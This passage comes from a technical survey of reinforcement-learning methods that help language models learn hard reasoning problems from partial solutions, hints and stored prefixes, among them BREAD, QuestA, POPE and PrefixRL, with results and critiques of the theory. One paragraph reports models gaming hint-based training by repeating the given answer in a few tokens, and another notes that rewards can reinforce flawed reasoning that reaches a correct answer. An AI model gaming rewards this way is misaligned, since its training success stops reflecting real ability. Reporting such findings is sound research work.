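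The success of the 20% rule is also hard to explain. The tokens it keeps supply 78% of the prefix's contribution to the gradient, yet leaving out the rest raised the average score by six points. Training on every prefix token made the model's answers much longer, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the model was copying superficial features of DeepSeek-R1's style. Their significance test repeated the sampling of answers but not the training, so it doesn't show how much these scores would vary between training runs.

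### Going back to early attempts

The prefixes in Thinking Seeds are at most a few updates old, so the method can't recover an idea that the model dropped long ago. In *Improving RL Exploration for LLM Reasoning through Retrospective Replay*, Dou, Wu and colleagues (2025) store promising states for longer. They argue that early in training a model may have the right idea for a hard problem but carry it out incorrectly. Training on the failure makes the whole answer less likely, including the good idea, so by the time the model could finish the solution, it no longer starts it.

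Their method uses the value model that PPO trains anyway, which predicts the reward from any partial answer. It works as follows:

1. When the model answers a question, store the partial answer with the highest predicted value.
2. If the answer is wrong, also store the highest-valued state from a reference solution.
3. Later, start some episodes from stored states, preferring those the model has tried least, and mask their tokens.
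4. Delete a state once the model solves the problem from it.

The buffer holds at most five states per problem. Dou and colleagues start filling it only after the value model has stabilized, because the model's early predictions are unreliable.

On the programming benchmark APPS+, the method solved 35.2% of problems, compared with 31.7% for PPO. It solved 34.5% using only states from reference solutions and 34.2% using only the model's own states, so most of the gain doesn't require reference solutions. On the hardest problems, the success rate rose from 5.0% to 7.9%, but using either source alone gave at most 6.4%. Gains in mathematics were smaller, at 1.9 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH.

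The predicted value can be misleading. If the model makes an error that the value model doesn't detect, the highest-valued state may come after that error. Attempts from that state can't reach a correct solution unless the model fixes the error. This may be why adding states from reference solutions helps.

### Agents and recorded tool outputs

For a model that uses tools, the state also includes what the tools returned. To train on its own states, the model has to run programs or searches in every episode. A recorded trajectory already contains the tool outputs, so resetting to a state in it avoids running those calls again.

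*Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. The method is called ReOPD. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the student acts, and the teacher gives the probabilities it would have assigned to each possible token at each step. The student learns to match these probabilities, which provide far more information than a single reward at the end.

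ReOPD gives the student the first few turns of a teacher's recorded trajectory, including the tool outputs. The student writes the next turn, the teacher scores the tokens in that turn, and the episode ends. ReOPD doesn't run the student's tool calls, because nothing depends on their outputs.

Whether to use the teacher's states or the student's is a trade-off, which Liao and colleagues call a two-sided distribution shift. Their ideal is to train the student in the states it really visits, towards the best possible action in each. They show that the gap between this ideal loss and the actual training loss is at most

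Σ_t [2B × TV(student's states, training states) + teacher's error in the training states]

where t counts turns, B is the largest possible loss and the teacher's error is how much the loss changes when the teacher's advice replaces the ideal action. Training in the student's own states makes the first term zero, but the second may be large. Suppose the student writes a confused program and gets an error message that the teacher would never have caused. The teacher may have no good idea of what to do next. Training in the teacher's states keeps its advice reliable, but the student may rarely visit them.

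*On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) provides evidence for the second problem. The teacher assigns lower and lower probability to the student's text as a trajectory goes on, and longer training doesn't fix this. The paper's method has the teacher write some turns early in training and gradually hands all of them to the student.

ReOPD instead trains mostly on early turns, where the two models' states differ least. The theoretically correct weight for a prefix involves the product of the student-to-teacher probability ratios over all its actions. Like any importance weight on long text, this product varies widely. Liao and colleagues replace the weight with 0.6^t, so the fifth turn is sampled about an eighth as often as the first. Favoring early turns also limits the mismatch that Gao and colleagues found in the later turns of stored conversations.

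The table shows average scores on mathematics problems with a Python tool. All the students are Qwen3 models, and the teachers had first improved through reinforcement learning.

| Teacher and student | Fine-tuning on the teacher's trajectories | On-policy distillation | ReOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B to 4B | 46.1 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| 8B to 4B | 45.0 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| 30B to 4B | – | 51.1 | 52.5 |
| 30B to 8B | – | 56.5 | 56.8 |

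Fine-tuning and ReOPD use the same recorded trajectories, but ReOPD scored 9 to 11 points higher. ReOPD also has the advantage of teacher feedback on what the student writes. On search tasks, it scored within 0.1 points of on-policy distillation and was at least four times as fast per rollout, or more than twice as fast if the teacher has to generate trajectories for this purpose.

Liao and colleagues say that the gains are largest when the gap between teacher and student is wide, but their results fit this only loosely. The 4B student gained less from the 30B teacher than from the 4B teacher. The 8B teacher produced the largest gain, although it scored lower than the 4B teacher (49.9 against 55.5).

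A more direct test supports the idea that the teacher's reliability matters. Liao and colleagues kept the 8B model as the teacher but took the prefixes from other models. The student did best with the teacher's own prefixes and worse with prefixes from larger or stronger models. So better trajectories don't always provide better states to learn from, at least when the learner depends on a teacher's advice about what to do in those states. This constraint doesn't apply to a learner that gets its reward from checking the final answer.

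## How much of a solution to give before the model takes over

A prefix can be a single sentence or nearly the whole solution. If it is too short, the model still can't solve a hard problem, and if it is too long, the model has almost nothing left to work out. The length matters most when the only feedback is a verifiable reward (a program's check of the final answer).

### Why hard problems produce no training signal

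GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers that are all wrong, and on a hard problem almost every group is like this. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, the chance that all eight answers in a group are wrong is 0.999^8, or 99.2%. If a prefix of the solution raises the success rate to one in four, this chance drops to 0.75^8, or about 10%. Too long a prefix also removes the signal, because the advantages are zero when all eight answers are correct.

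Models often fail every attempt at a training problem. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems in a widely used training set, even with 32 attempts at each. *BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a smaller model failed all eight attempts at nearly half of its training problems.

Qu and colleagues tried the usual remedies on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row. A bonus for less predictable text and looser clipping, which lets rare successes have a larger effect, both made the outputs more and more random without solving more problems. Optimizing pass@k directly made the results worse. This method spreads credit across a group of attempts only if the group already contains a success.

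Qu and colleagues also mixed in easier problems, hoping the skills would carry over. After training on 256 hard problems alone, the model solved them in 13.6% of attempts. With 256 easy problems added, the rate fell to 8.2%, and with about 1,000 it fell to 2.2%. They attribute the drop to ray interference, in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn rewards and holds back progress on the others. Dilution may explain some of the drop, since hard problems make up only a fifth of the largest mixture. But in a test with one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning much more than a related one of the same difficulty, which dilution can't explain.

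### Sliding the start back through a solution

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) explains the appeal of partial solutions with the same arithmetic as the combination lock. The chance of getting every step right at once falls exponentially with the number of steps, but a model given all but the last step can soon learn that step and then work backward through the earlier ones.

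*Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen et al., 2024) applied this backward order, used earlier in games, to language models. Its method, R3, first fine-tunes the model on a dataset's written solutions. It then cuts each solution at five or six points, at line breaks where possible, and trains the model with PPO to continue from those points.

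Xi and colleagues tried two schedules. The staged schedule first has the model take over near the answer, then gradually moves the starting point earlier in the solution, as Salimans and Chen did in Montezuma's Revenge. The other, used in the final version of R3, mixes all the starting points from the start of training. With Llama2-7B, the staged schedule averaged 62.8% on eight reasoning tasks, only slightly above the 61.5% for reinforcement learning from the question alone. The mixed schedule averaged 65.6%.

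This is the reverse of the result in Pommerman, where only the backward order worked. The staged model's accuracy dropped whenever the start moved back, as also happened in *Backplay*, whereas the model trained on the mixture kept practicing from every starting point. The tasks also differ in difficulty. A fine-tuned model can already finish many of these solutions from any cut, so it doesn't have to learn the later steps first. Amani and colleagues cite theoretical work that similarly suggests an ordered curriculum helps when easy examples are rare in the mixture and may be unnecessary when they are plentiful.

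The hardest starting points, those furthest from the answer, seem to matter most. Leaving them out hurt R3's performance more than leaving out any others, while leaving out the nearest ones made little difference.

R3 cuts every solution into about the same number of pieces, however hard the problem is. Amani and colleagues instead adjust the length for each problem. Their method, AdaBack, keeps an interval of possible shares of the solution to reveal, which at first runs from 0 to 100%:

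1. Draw a share at random from the problem's interval, reveal that much of the solution, and sample a group of continuations.
2. If the average reward is below a threshold, make this share the new lower limit.
3. Otherwise, make it the new upper limit and reset the lower limit to 0.
4. Train on the continuations, and repeat when the problem comes up again.

Suppose the model succeeds with 60% of a solution revealed. AdaBack then picks the next share from the interval 0–60%. If the model fails with 20%, the interval becomes 20–60%. If it then succeeds with 40%, the interval becomes 0–40%. AdaBack also occasionally reveals none of the solution, so that the model trains under test conditions too. In a large dataset, each problem comes up too rarely for this search to get far, so AdaBack has to rely on averages over the other problems.

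Amani and colleagues compared AdaBack with R3 on the same solutions. On DeepScaleR, the hardest of three mathematics datasets, AdaBack scored 9.0% against R3's 6.6% with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and 10.6% against 9.6% with a 3-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, the easiest, R3 scored 2.3 points higher with the smaller model and 0.9 points higher with the larger. Amani and colleagues suggest that R3 benefits there from solutions that divide neatly into lines, whereas AdaBack may cut in the middle of a step. Neither method helps much when ordinary reinforcement learning quickly solves the whole training set, as it did with Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct on the MATH dataset.

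### A task that defeats both imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning

Amani and colleagues also constructed a task, the chain of parities, that a model can learn from partial solutions but not from the standard methods. The input is a row of 16 random bits. For each input bit x_i, the model writes a bit y_i of its own choice and then a check bit z_i, which must satisfy

z_i = x_i ⊕ y_i ⊕ z_{i−1}, with z_0 = 0

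The operation ⊕ gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. For the input 1, 0, 1 and the free choices 0, 1, 1, the correct check bits are 1, 0, 0. A model that guesses gets all 16 check bits right once in 65,536 tries, so it almost never gets the full reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Imitation fails for a different reason. The model has to discover which three earlier bits determine each check bit, but no single bit or pair of bits in the training examples helps predict that check bit, so a partly correct guess gives training nothing to build on. In theory, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as the square of the input length. For 16 bits the square is only 256, and Amani and colleagues used 1,024 examples, so the evidence that imitation fails at this size comes from their experiment rather than the theory. Fine-tuning taught the model the output format but not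 how to compute the check bits. Reinforcement learning then started with almost the same tiny chance of success, so combining the two didn't help.

If the model receives everything except the last two bits, it is right half the time. When it tries several continuations from this point, some begin with y = 0 and others with y = 1, and the correct check bit differs between them although everything else is the same. The model can therefore learn from the rewards that the check bit depends on y. It still has to find the other two relevant bits, which takes a number of examples roughly proportional to the input length. It can then move back to the previous pair.

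A written solution contains only one choice of y for each prefix. Resetting to the prefix lets the model try the other choice and reveals its outcome, which improves credit assignment as well as shortening the search.

With Llama 3.2 1B, AdaBack learned the task in under 700 iterations. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning stayed at 0.1, the reward for correct formatting alone. R3 reached 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations, so an unordered mixture of partial solutions also works here, but much more slowly. Imitation does help with ordinary mathematics problems, which are less demanding than this task.

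### Giving help only after failure

BREAD first lets the model try each problem alone. If at least one of its eight answers is correct, BREAD trains the model on them as usual. If all eight fail, BREAD divides an expert's solution into ten parts and searches for how much of it to give the model. It starts with half, gives more if every new answer fails and less if every one succeeds, and stops when a group contains both correct and incorrect answers. This search can take three or four extra groups of answers, but BREAD runs it only on problems that would otherwise provide no training signal. On the dataset NuminaMath-CoT, BREAD needed expert solutions for 37% of the problems.

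Zhang and colleagues designed their method for small models, which often can't learn by copying much larger ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA fell from 25.8% to 12.1% after fine-tuning on 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

An expert's states can be useful to a student that can't copy the expert's actions. For example, an expert might go from position 0 to position 100 in jumps of ten, while the student can move only one position left or right. Moving at random, the student needs on the order of 10,000 moves to have a reasonable chance of reaching 100, but only on the order of 100 to get from one of the expert's stops to the next. If it starts at the last stop before 100 and works backwards, it can put together a route of about 1,000 moves.

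Zhang and colleagues also selected 500 problems that a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had failed three times. They trained on 400 and tested on the other 100. Fine-tuning, GRPO and the two combined improved little or not at all on the test problems, while BREAD improved steadily.

BREAD needs a full solution to each problem, but the method in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) needs only the final answer. Before training, the model is given each question with its answer, generates an explanation of why the answer is correct, and turns the explanation into a short hint about the knowledge required. If all eight attempts at a question fail during training, the model makes eight more, seven with the hint and one without. The method introduces hints only after ordinary training has stopped improving the model.

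With Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, the full method scored 58.0% on MATH 500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Giving hints from the start of training lowered the score to 56.1%, and giving them on every problem lowered it to 53.1%. Both scores are below the 56.9% for ordinary GRPO.

Chen and colleagues report that the method also raises the model's upper limit, measured by pass@1,024. On GPQA, pass@1,024 was 67.2% for the original model, about 64% after GRPO and 69.7% after training with hints. But GPQA is multiple-choice, so a model guessing at random would almost certainly answer each question correctly at least once in 1,024 tries. The increase may partly reflect more varied guesses.

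A problem that needs help early in training may not need it later. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) therefore uses a controller to keep adjusting the prefix length for each problem. It criticizes methods that choose the lengths once, from the original model's success rates, because the same prefix makes the problem too easy as the model improves. If the success rate from a prefix rises to 95%, about two-thirds of groups of eight samples will be entirely correct.

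### Prefixes and hints

So far, "help" has meant both prefixes and hints. A prefix in the strict sense is the beginning of the model's answer. The model could reach the same state without help by writing the same tokens, however unlikely that is. R3 and AdaBack use prefixes of this kind. A hint in the prompt changes the problem, because nothing the model writes can add text to the question. The guarantees for PSDP and similar algorithms concern states that a good policy visits, so they don't directly cover practice on questions with hints. For that practice to help on the original questions, the model has to generalize from one prompt to another.

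*QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds part of a solution after the question, under the heading "Hint". The hint comes from DeepSeek-R1's final write-up, without the long reasoning that precedes it. Training starts with the first 50% of the write-up and later switches to 25%.

A problem's difficulty doesn't fall evenly as the hint gets longer. Li and colleagues tested this before training on about 26,000 problems, with eight attempts at each.

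| Share of the write-up in the prompt | Problems with no correct answer | Problems with eight correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,812 | 6,391 |
| 10% | 3,589 | 6,506 |
| 25% | 3,155 | 7,159 |
| 50% | 143 | 17,741 |

The first quarter of a written solution barely helps the model, but the first half often reveals the main idea. In one published example, the problem is to find which values a function can take at 1,000, and the hint already includes the fact that the function either leaves each even number unchanged or swaps it with another.

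Training with QuestA raised Nemotron-1.5B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 53.1% to 63.3%. The same training without hints reached 60.4%, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning on hard problems. Training with hints matched the no-hint score in about half as many steps. However, a run whose hints gave 50% of the solution throughout reached only 60.3%, while the best run used hints of that length for only 100 of its 2,000 steps.

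Li and colleagues prove that a hint can reduce the number of samples needed to roughly its square root. Suppose a model writes a suitable first half of a solution once in 1,000 tries and, given that half, completes the solution once in 1,000 tries. It then needs about a million tries to solve the problem alone, but only about a thousand with the first half as a hint. However, in their proof, a solution found with the hint counts as a solution to the original question and is used to update the original policy. The proof therefore assumes that what is learned with the hint transfers to the question without it, whereas a real model has to achieve that transfer.

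A model trained with hints may not learn to solve problems without them if the hints reveal too much. Chen and colleagues compared four kinds of help and found that accuracy fell as the help revealed more. Abstract hints did best, followed by the first quarter of a solution, a full explanation, and the answer itself. A model that sees the answer in training can earn the reward by repeating it. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the same shortcut with complete hints. The model quickly earned high training rewards with answers only a few tokens long, but did worse without hints. Giving hints only after the model failed prevented this shortcut.

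A mixture of successes and failures is therefore not enough to show that a hint is useful. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also measures how strongly the correct answers depend on the hint. If a model is stuck on x² − 5x + 6, a hint to try factoring is something it could have thought of itself. Giving it the factors (x − 2)(x − 3) does the step for it, so success is less likely to carry over to attempts without the hint.

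POPE, the method of Qu and colleagues, has features of both. It uses the beginning of a human-written solution, but places it in the prompt with an instruction to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops. An earlier version appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*. The procedure is simple:

1. Sample answers from the original model with prefixes of several evenly spaced lengths.
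2. Keep the shortest prefix that leads to at least one correct answer. If none does, choose a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. Train on equal numbers of problems with and without their prefixes, and never train on the prefix tokens.

### How much the help adds

The next table compares these methods with reinforcement learning on the same problems without partial solutions or hints. Scores are percentages from tests in which the model gets no such help. The rows use different models and tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

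| Method | Model | Test | Ordinary RL | Imitation, then RL | RL with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3 | Llama2-7B | eight reasoning tasks | – | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| AdaBack | Llama-3 3B | DeepScaleR | 6.6 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| BREAD | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | NuminaMath-CoT | 47.5 | 53.7 | 64.7 |
| Self-generated hints | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | six benchmarks | 35.9 | – | 37.5 |
| QuestA | Nemotron-1.5B | five mathematics benchmarks | 60.4 | – | 63.3 |
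| POPE | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | HMMT 2025 | 31.0 | – | 37.8 |

BREAD has the largest lead, but its size depends on the dataset. On MATH, the same model scored 84.3% with BREAD and 84.6% with imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Xi and colleagues report the best result from each training run, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate, although R3 was the steadier method in their experiments. None of these models has more than 7 billion parameters.

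POPE helped most on the problems it trained on. With about 1,000 easy problems mixed into training, it raised success on the hard training problems from 2.2% to 14.0%, tested without prefixes. On new competition problems, the gain was 3.4 points on HMMT 2025 and only 0.1 on the easier AIME 2025. Fine-tuning on the full human solutions instead lowered the AIME score from the original model's 48.1% to 33.9%, probably because terse human solutions differ so much from the model's own reasoning.

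*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) makes hard problems easier by rewriting them in easier forms instead of giving partial solutions, and it raises the difficulty as the model learns. It reports that up to 18.9% of hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1–4% for earlier methods, though those figures come from separate papers.

### Why practice with a prefix might carry over

POPE never trains the model to write the prefix, and each problem has only one, so it is unclear why the model should get better at solving the problem from the beginning. Qu and colleagues call their explanation stitching. They suppose that the model can learn to finish the solution by ordinary trial and error from certain good states. The prefix takes the model to one of these states, and practice teaches it to finish from there. Without the prefix, the model then only has to reach a good state, because it already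 knows how to continue.

Suppose the model reaches a good state on its own once in 50 tries and finishes from there once in 100. It solves the whole problem once in 5,000 tries, and only 0.16% of groups of eight contain a correct answer. If practice with the prefix raises the chance of finishing from that state to one in two, the model solves the whole problem once in 100 tries, and 7.7% of groups contain a correct answer. GRPO can then reinforce the openings that led to these correct answers, so the model reaches good states more often.

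This doesn't work if the model almost never reaches a good state. In the random walk that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the pieces fit together because each one ends exactly where the next begins. But a language model will almost never write a human's opening word for word. Qu and colleagues therefore think of the state as the model's internal representation of the problem, which can be similar after two different texts.

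Qu and colleagues also argue that a reasoning model given a prefix often restates the problem, checks earlier steps and backs up to try something else. It therefore practises from points nearer the beginning, including some that it might reach without help. They think this is why one fixed prefix is enough for POPE, whereas AdaBack, which they note was developed with models that write short answers, has to keep adjusting the prefix length.

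To test this, they changed the instruction so that the model had to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning anything in the partial solution. The model trained with the new instruction solved more problems when given a partial solution but fewer without one, as the explanation predicts. On one problem they examined closely, the model trained with the original instruction reused ideas from the partial solution when solving the problem without it, while the other model took a different approach.

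However, the new instruction may have reduced transfer in another way, by asking for an answer that starts in the middle. Such an answer looks less like an ordinary solution whether or not the model's internal states overlap. Setlur and colleagues examine the stitching explanation further with PrefixRL, which also trains on problems with and without prefixes.

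## PrefixRL: training on hard problems from the start of a correct solution

PrefixRL, which Setlur and colleagues introduce in *Reuse your FLOPs*, uses solutions from the model it is about to train, whereas POPE uses solutions written by people. Even a model that almost always fails on a problem solves it occasionally, and earlier runs may already have produced one of these rare solutions. The title refers to the computation this saves, which is commonly measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations).

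### Building the training set

Setlur and colleagues started with 1,000 mathematics problems on which Llama-3.1-8B had failed all 512 attempts. They had first fine-tuned this model on long reasoning examples, because the original doesn't reason at length. The method then has five steps:

1. Let the model keep answering each problem until one answer is correct, and store that solution.
2. Cut the solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length.
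3. Place each prefix at the start of the model's own answer, which gives 3,000 prefixed problems.
4. Add the 1,000 original problems without a prefix.
5. Train on all 4,000 with a policy gradient, using eight answers per problem, and mask the prefix tokens.

A model that solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing the first 512, so failing 512 times doesn't mean the problem is impossible for it.

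The prefixes stay the same throughout training. On five problems, Setlur and colleagues measured how the success rate depends on the length of the prefix. The rate stayed near zero until the prefix included a key step, such as the choice of a particular lemma, and then jumped. Cutting each solution at three random points makes it likely that at least one of its prefixes includes such a step.

### A guarantee about perfect policies

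Setlur and colleagues prove that adding prefixed problems does not change the best policies if every stored solution is correct and the policy class contains a policy μ that writes each stored solution with certainty. Under these assumptions, every policy that maximizes PrefixRL's objective, the expected number of solved problems out of the 4,000, also maximizes success on the 1,000 plain problems.

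The policy μ solves all 4,000 problems, because it solves the plain ones and can finish its own solutions from any point. So every policy that maximizes the objective must also solve all 4,000, including the 1,000 plain ones.

The second assumption is nearly true in practice, because a network with billions of parameters can memorize 1,000 solutions. But this also shows that the theorem guarantees little, since a policy that has memorized the solutions satisfies it and may be no better at new problems.

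The theorem also doesn't cover imperfect policies. Suppose policy A solves all 3,000 prefixed problems and no plain ones, while policy B solves all 1,000 plain problems and 1,900 prefixed ones. PrefixRL's objective counts both kinds, so A scores higher, by 3,000 to 2,900, even though it can't solve any of the problems without a prefix.

If the prefixes come from a source the model can't reproduce, even the best policy may do worse on some problems without prefixes in order to do better on prefixed ones, much as PSDP did worse from the ordinary start in the two-step example.

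### When a flawed solution gets the right answer

"Correct" in these assumptions means only that the final answer passes the check, so the theorem still holds when a solution reaches the right answer through a mistake or a guess.

On very hard problems, many solutions that reach the correct answer may be flawed. Suppose a model finds a sound solution once in 10,000 attempts but gets the right answer by faulty reasoning once in 1,000. Then the first solution with a correct answer has faulty reasoning about 91% of the time. Setlur and colleagues keep that first solution without checking its reasoning.

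One of the published prefixes contains this kind of error. The problem is to colour the corners of a cube black or white so that whenever a corner's three neighbours share a colour, the corner has that colour too. The model tries making one corner black and its three neighbours white, which already breaks the rule. It misses this and checks the other corners until it reaches a contradiction elsewhere.

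From a flawed prefix, the model can get the reward by finding the error and starting again, which is a useful skill. But it can also get the reward by repeating the faulty argument or guessing the answer, and training then reinforces those behaviors. Masking the prefix keeps the model from learning to write the flawed opening, but the model can still learn a flawed ending.

### How many updates it takes

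Setlur and colleagues also bound the loss of a version of PrefixRL that uses the natural policy gradient. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ O(√(KL(μ‖π_0)/T) + √(log(T|F|/δ)/N))

Here π_0 is the base model, T is the number of updates, N is the number of continuations per update, and |F| is the number of candidate value functions. Unlike the bound for DR-PO, this bound has no coverage coefficients, because the reset states come from μ, which is an optimal policy. But the class F must contain the action values of every policy, and the update must be able to change the policy in each state separately. These conditions play a similar role to policy completeness in PSDP.

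The first term depends on how far μ is from the base model, π_0. Sampling from π_0 until an answer is correct has the same effect as discarding its wrong answers. If the model succeeds with probability p, each correct answer becomes 1/p times as likely, so the KL divergence is log(1/p). The average number of attempts, R, is also 1/p, so the divergence equals log R, which is 6.9 for R = 1,000 and 13.8 for R = 1,000,000. This thousandfold increase in R therefore only doubles the number of updates needed to keep the first term the same.

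However, the assumptions use a different μ from this calculation, one that always writes the single stored solution. The KL divergence for that μ depends on how likely the base model is to write that exact text. If the base model gives each token of a 10,000-token solution a probability of 0.9, the divergence is about 1,054 instead of 7. For the divergence to be the logarithm of R, training would have to draw fresh correct solutions instead of reusing one per problem.

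The bound also seems to lack a factor that grows with the length H of the answer. The performance difference identity sums the advantages over all steps, but the proof averages them. On a two-step lock, random play succeeds a quarter of the time, so it falls 3/4 short of the optimum. The correct actions have advantages of 1/4 and 1/2 over random play, which add up to 3/4 but average only 3/8. Restoring the sum multiplies the first term of the bound by about √H and the second by H. The bound is still polynomial, but it is much weaker for answers of thousands of tokens.

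### A lock that comes with its combination

Setlur and colleagues use the combination lock to show how large the advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning can be. After a billion episodes on a 100-step lock, a learner without a stored solution has about one chance in 10^21 of having opened it. PrefixRL needs only polynomially many episodes, because it can learn the last steps first, as PSDP does.

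But PrefixRL starts with a stored solution that contains the combination, which random play would need about 2^100 attempts to find. The bound includes only the logarithm of this number, about 69, so it understates the search required. The separation therefore applies when someone else supplies the solution or the search for it has already been done.

In the main experiments, the base model finds its own solutions, so the benefit must be less extreme. It comes partly from reusing each rare success. With 128 problems per update and 400 updates, PrefixRL generates about 300 continuations of each stored solution. Ordinary training on the same 1,000 problems makes about 410 attempts at each. If the success rate stays at one in 2,000, it produces no correct solution to about 80% of the problems.

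### What the stored solutions cost

A fair comparison has to include the computation used to find the solutions. Setlur and colleagues use a standard approximation in which generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes another 6. An answer that is generated and then used for training therefore takes four times as much computation as one that is only generated.

For Llama, the selection rule implies that a first success usually takes more than 512 attempts. Generating 512 answers to each of 1,000 problems takes as much compute as training on 128,000 answers of the same length. An ordinary run of 400 updates trains on about 410,000 answers, so the search takes at least 31% as much compute as such a run.

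Setlur and colleagues include this compute in their curves for any method that needs the stored solutions. They leave out the compute used to find 1,000 suitable problems, but all the methods share that. PrefixRL makes up for some of its initial compute during training, because the model writes only the rest of each prefixed answer. On average it generates less than half as many tokens per batch as ordinary training.

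A lab that already has solutions from earlier work needs no extra search, so the 31% matters for a lab that has to find them from scratch.

### Results, and what each one is compared with

The strongest baseline, labeled "fine-tuning, then RL" in the table, first fine-tunes the model on the stored solutions and then trains it with ordinary reinforcement learning. No test uses prefixes, and the competition results are for Llama.

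| Result | PrefixRL's advantage | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training problems, Llama | 45 points | fine-tuning, then RL |
| Accuracy on training problems, Qwen3-4B | 30 points | fine-tuning, then RL |
| Compute to reach the same training reward | about half | fine-tuning, then RL |
| AIME 2025, one attempt | 12 points | fine-tuning, then RL |
| AIME 2025, one attempt | 23.1 points (from 38.2% to 61.3%) | unnamed baseline |
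| HMMT 2025, one attempt | 20.2 points (from 29.2% to 49.4%) | unnamed baseline |

The plots for the last two rows show the base model and ordinary reinforcement learning, so the unnamed baseline is probably one of these. If both AIME figures refer to the same PrefixRL run, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning scored about 49%. PrefixRL's 12-point gain over that method better measures what resets add, because both use the same stored solutions.

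Setlur and colleagues report that PrefixRL's advantage on AIME generally grows with more attempts per problem, though not steadily. It is 23 points with one attempt, 18 with eight and 28 with 64. On the training problems, PrefixRL kept raising pass@32 while the baselines levelled off. This suggests that it helped the model solve new problems, instead of only raising its success rate on problems it could already sometimes solve.

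The gains on the training problems may look larger than they would in ordinary use, because Setlur and colleagues chose only problems from which ordinary reinforcement learning gets almost no signal. Another baseline, which trains on the stored solutions with importance weights, was also at a disadvantage. Its weights include a factor of roughly 1/R, where R is the number of attempts it took to find a solution, so a solution that took 1,000 attempts counts for very little. The reported confidence intervals cover variation between problems but not between training runs.

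### Why the training signal is stronger

Fine-tuning on the stored solutions is a poor start because it greatly reduces the entropy of the model's next-token predictions. The entropy falls further during reinforcement learning, to as little as 0.01. This leaves the model few alternatives to explore, and pass@64 on the training problems drops after about 100 updates. PrefixRL keeps most of the entropy because it never trains the model to copy the solutions.

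PrefixRL's gradients are also larger on average and less variable than those of ordinary or importance-weighted training. They are larger because more groups contain both successes and failures, and they vary less partly because the model writes shorter continuations. The importance-weighted run had a spike in its gradient, a sign of instability.

These measurements mostly explain why the model learns faster on prefixed problems, which make up three-quarters of PrefixRL's training set. A more relevant result is that, on problems without a prefix, all eight answers failed less often with PrefixRL than with ordinary training, so practice with prefixes must also have helped there.

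### Prefixes from another model

Setlur and colleagues also trained Llama on prefixes of solutions by Qwen3-4B. The gains were similar to those from Llama's own solutions, on both the training problems and AIME. Qwen needed fewer attempts than Llama to find a solution, so producing the prefixes took less compute.

Llama's prefixes helped Qwen less than Qwen's helped Llama, and they took more compute to collect. Setlur and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's solutions contain fewer openings that reveal a good strategy. But the two models also differ in style and training data, so this pair of experiments can't show whether strength is the reason.

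### Improvement where there was no training

PrefixRL normally also trains on problems without a prefix, so some improvement on them is expected. To isolate the effect of the prefixes, Setlur and colleagues trained only on prefixed problems and tested at every prefix length, including zero. Performance without a prefix still improved, an effect they call back-generalization.

Success rose first at prefix lengths near those used in training, then at shorter ones, and finally with no prefix. When training used only very long prefixes, the gains took much longer to reach problems without a prefix, but they were measurable there after 800 updates. Llama, when trained with very long prefixes of Qwen's solutions, improved little on problems without a prefix even after 800 updates.

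A learner that stores a separate entry for each state could not improve in this way. Practice from step 11 of the lock would leave its entries for the first ten steps unchanged, so it would benefit only when it happened to reach step 11. A language model almost never reaches a given long prefix by chance. If it gives each token of a 5,000-token prefix a probability of 0.9, it will write that exact prefix about once in 10^229 tries. If the model stored a separate entry for each text, practice from that prefix would therefore have no visible effect on the plain problem.

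A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so training the model to continue from a prefix also changes what it writes when given only the question. This change can help or hurt, and none of the theorems predicts which.

### Strategies that appear and disappear

To see what transfers, Setlur and colleagues trained a model on prefixes of one solution to each of two hard problems. They used keywords to track which strategy the model used.

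For one of the problems, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, a result about networks. At first, the model mentioned it in about 90% of its continuations. This share fell steadily during training, although the prefixes didn't change, and the share that mentioned a theorem by Dirichlet rose from under 2%. The same shifts appeared when the model answered the question without a prefix, including in the early part of its answers.

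Setlur and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple version of stitching, in which the model only gets better at finishing from certain states and benefits when it happens to reach one. That would leave the model's openings unchanged, but they changed in states that training never started from.

This doesn't rule out the broader version of stitching proposed for POPE, in which different texts can lead to similar internal states. Setlur and colleagues suggest much the same explanation for their own results.

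The experiment covers only two problems, which is very few for drawing conclusions about how a model learns. Keywords are also a rough measure of strategy, because a model doesn't always name the theorems it uses, and may mention others that it doesn't use. The experiment shows that the model can depart from the strategy in its prefix, but not how often it finds a better one.

### Practising one problem with another in view

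In another experiment, the model saw one problem with a full solution before it had to solve a different one. Setlur and colleagues used three problems:

- The league problem has 30 teams in two divisions and asks for the smallest number of games that lets every team play equally often.
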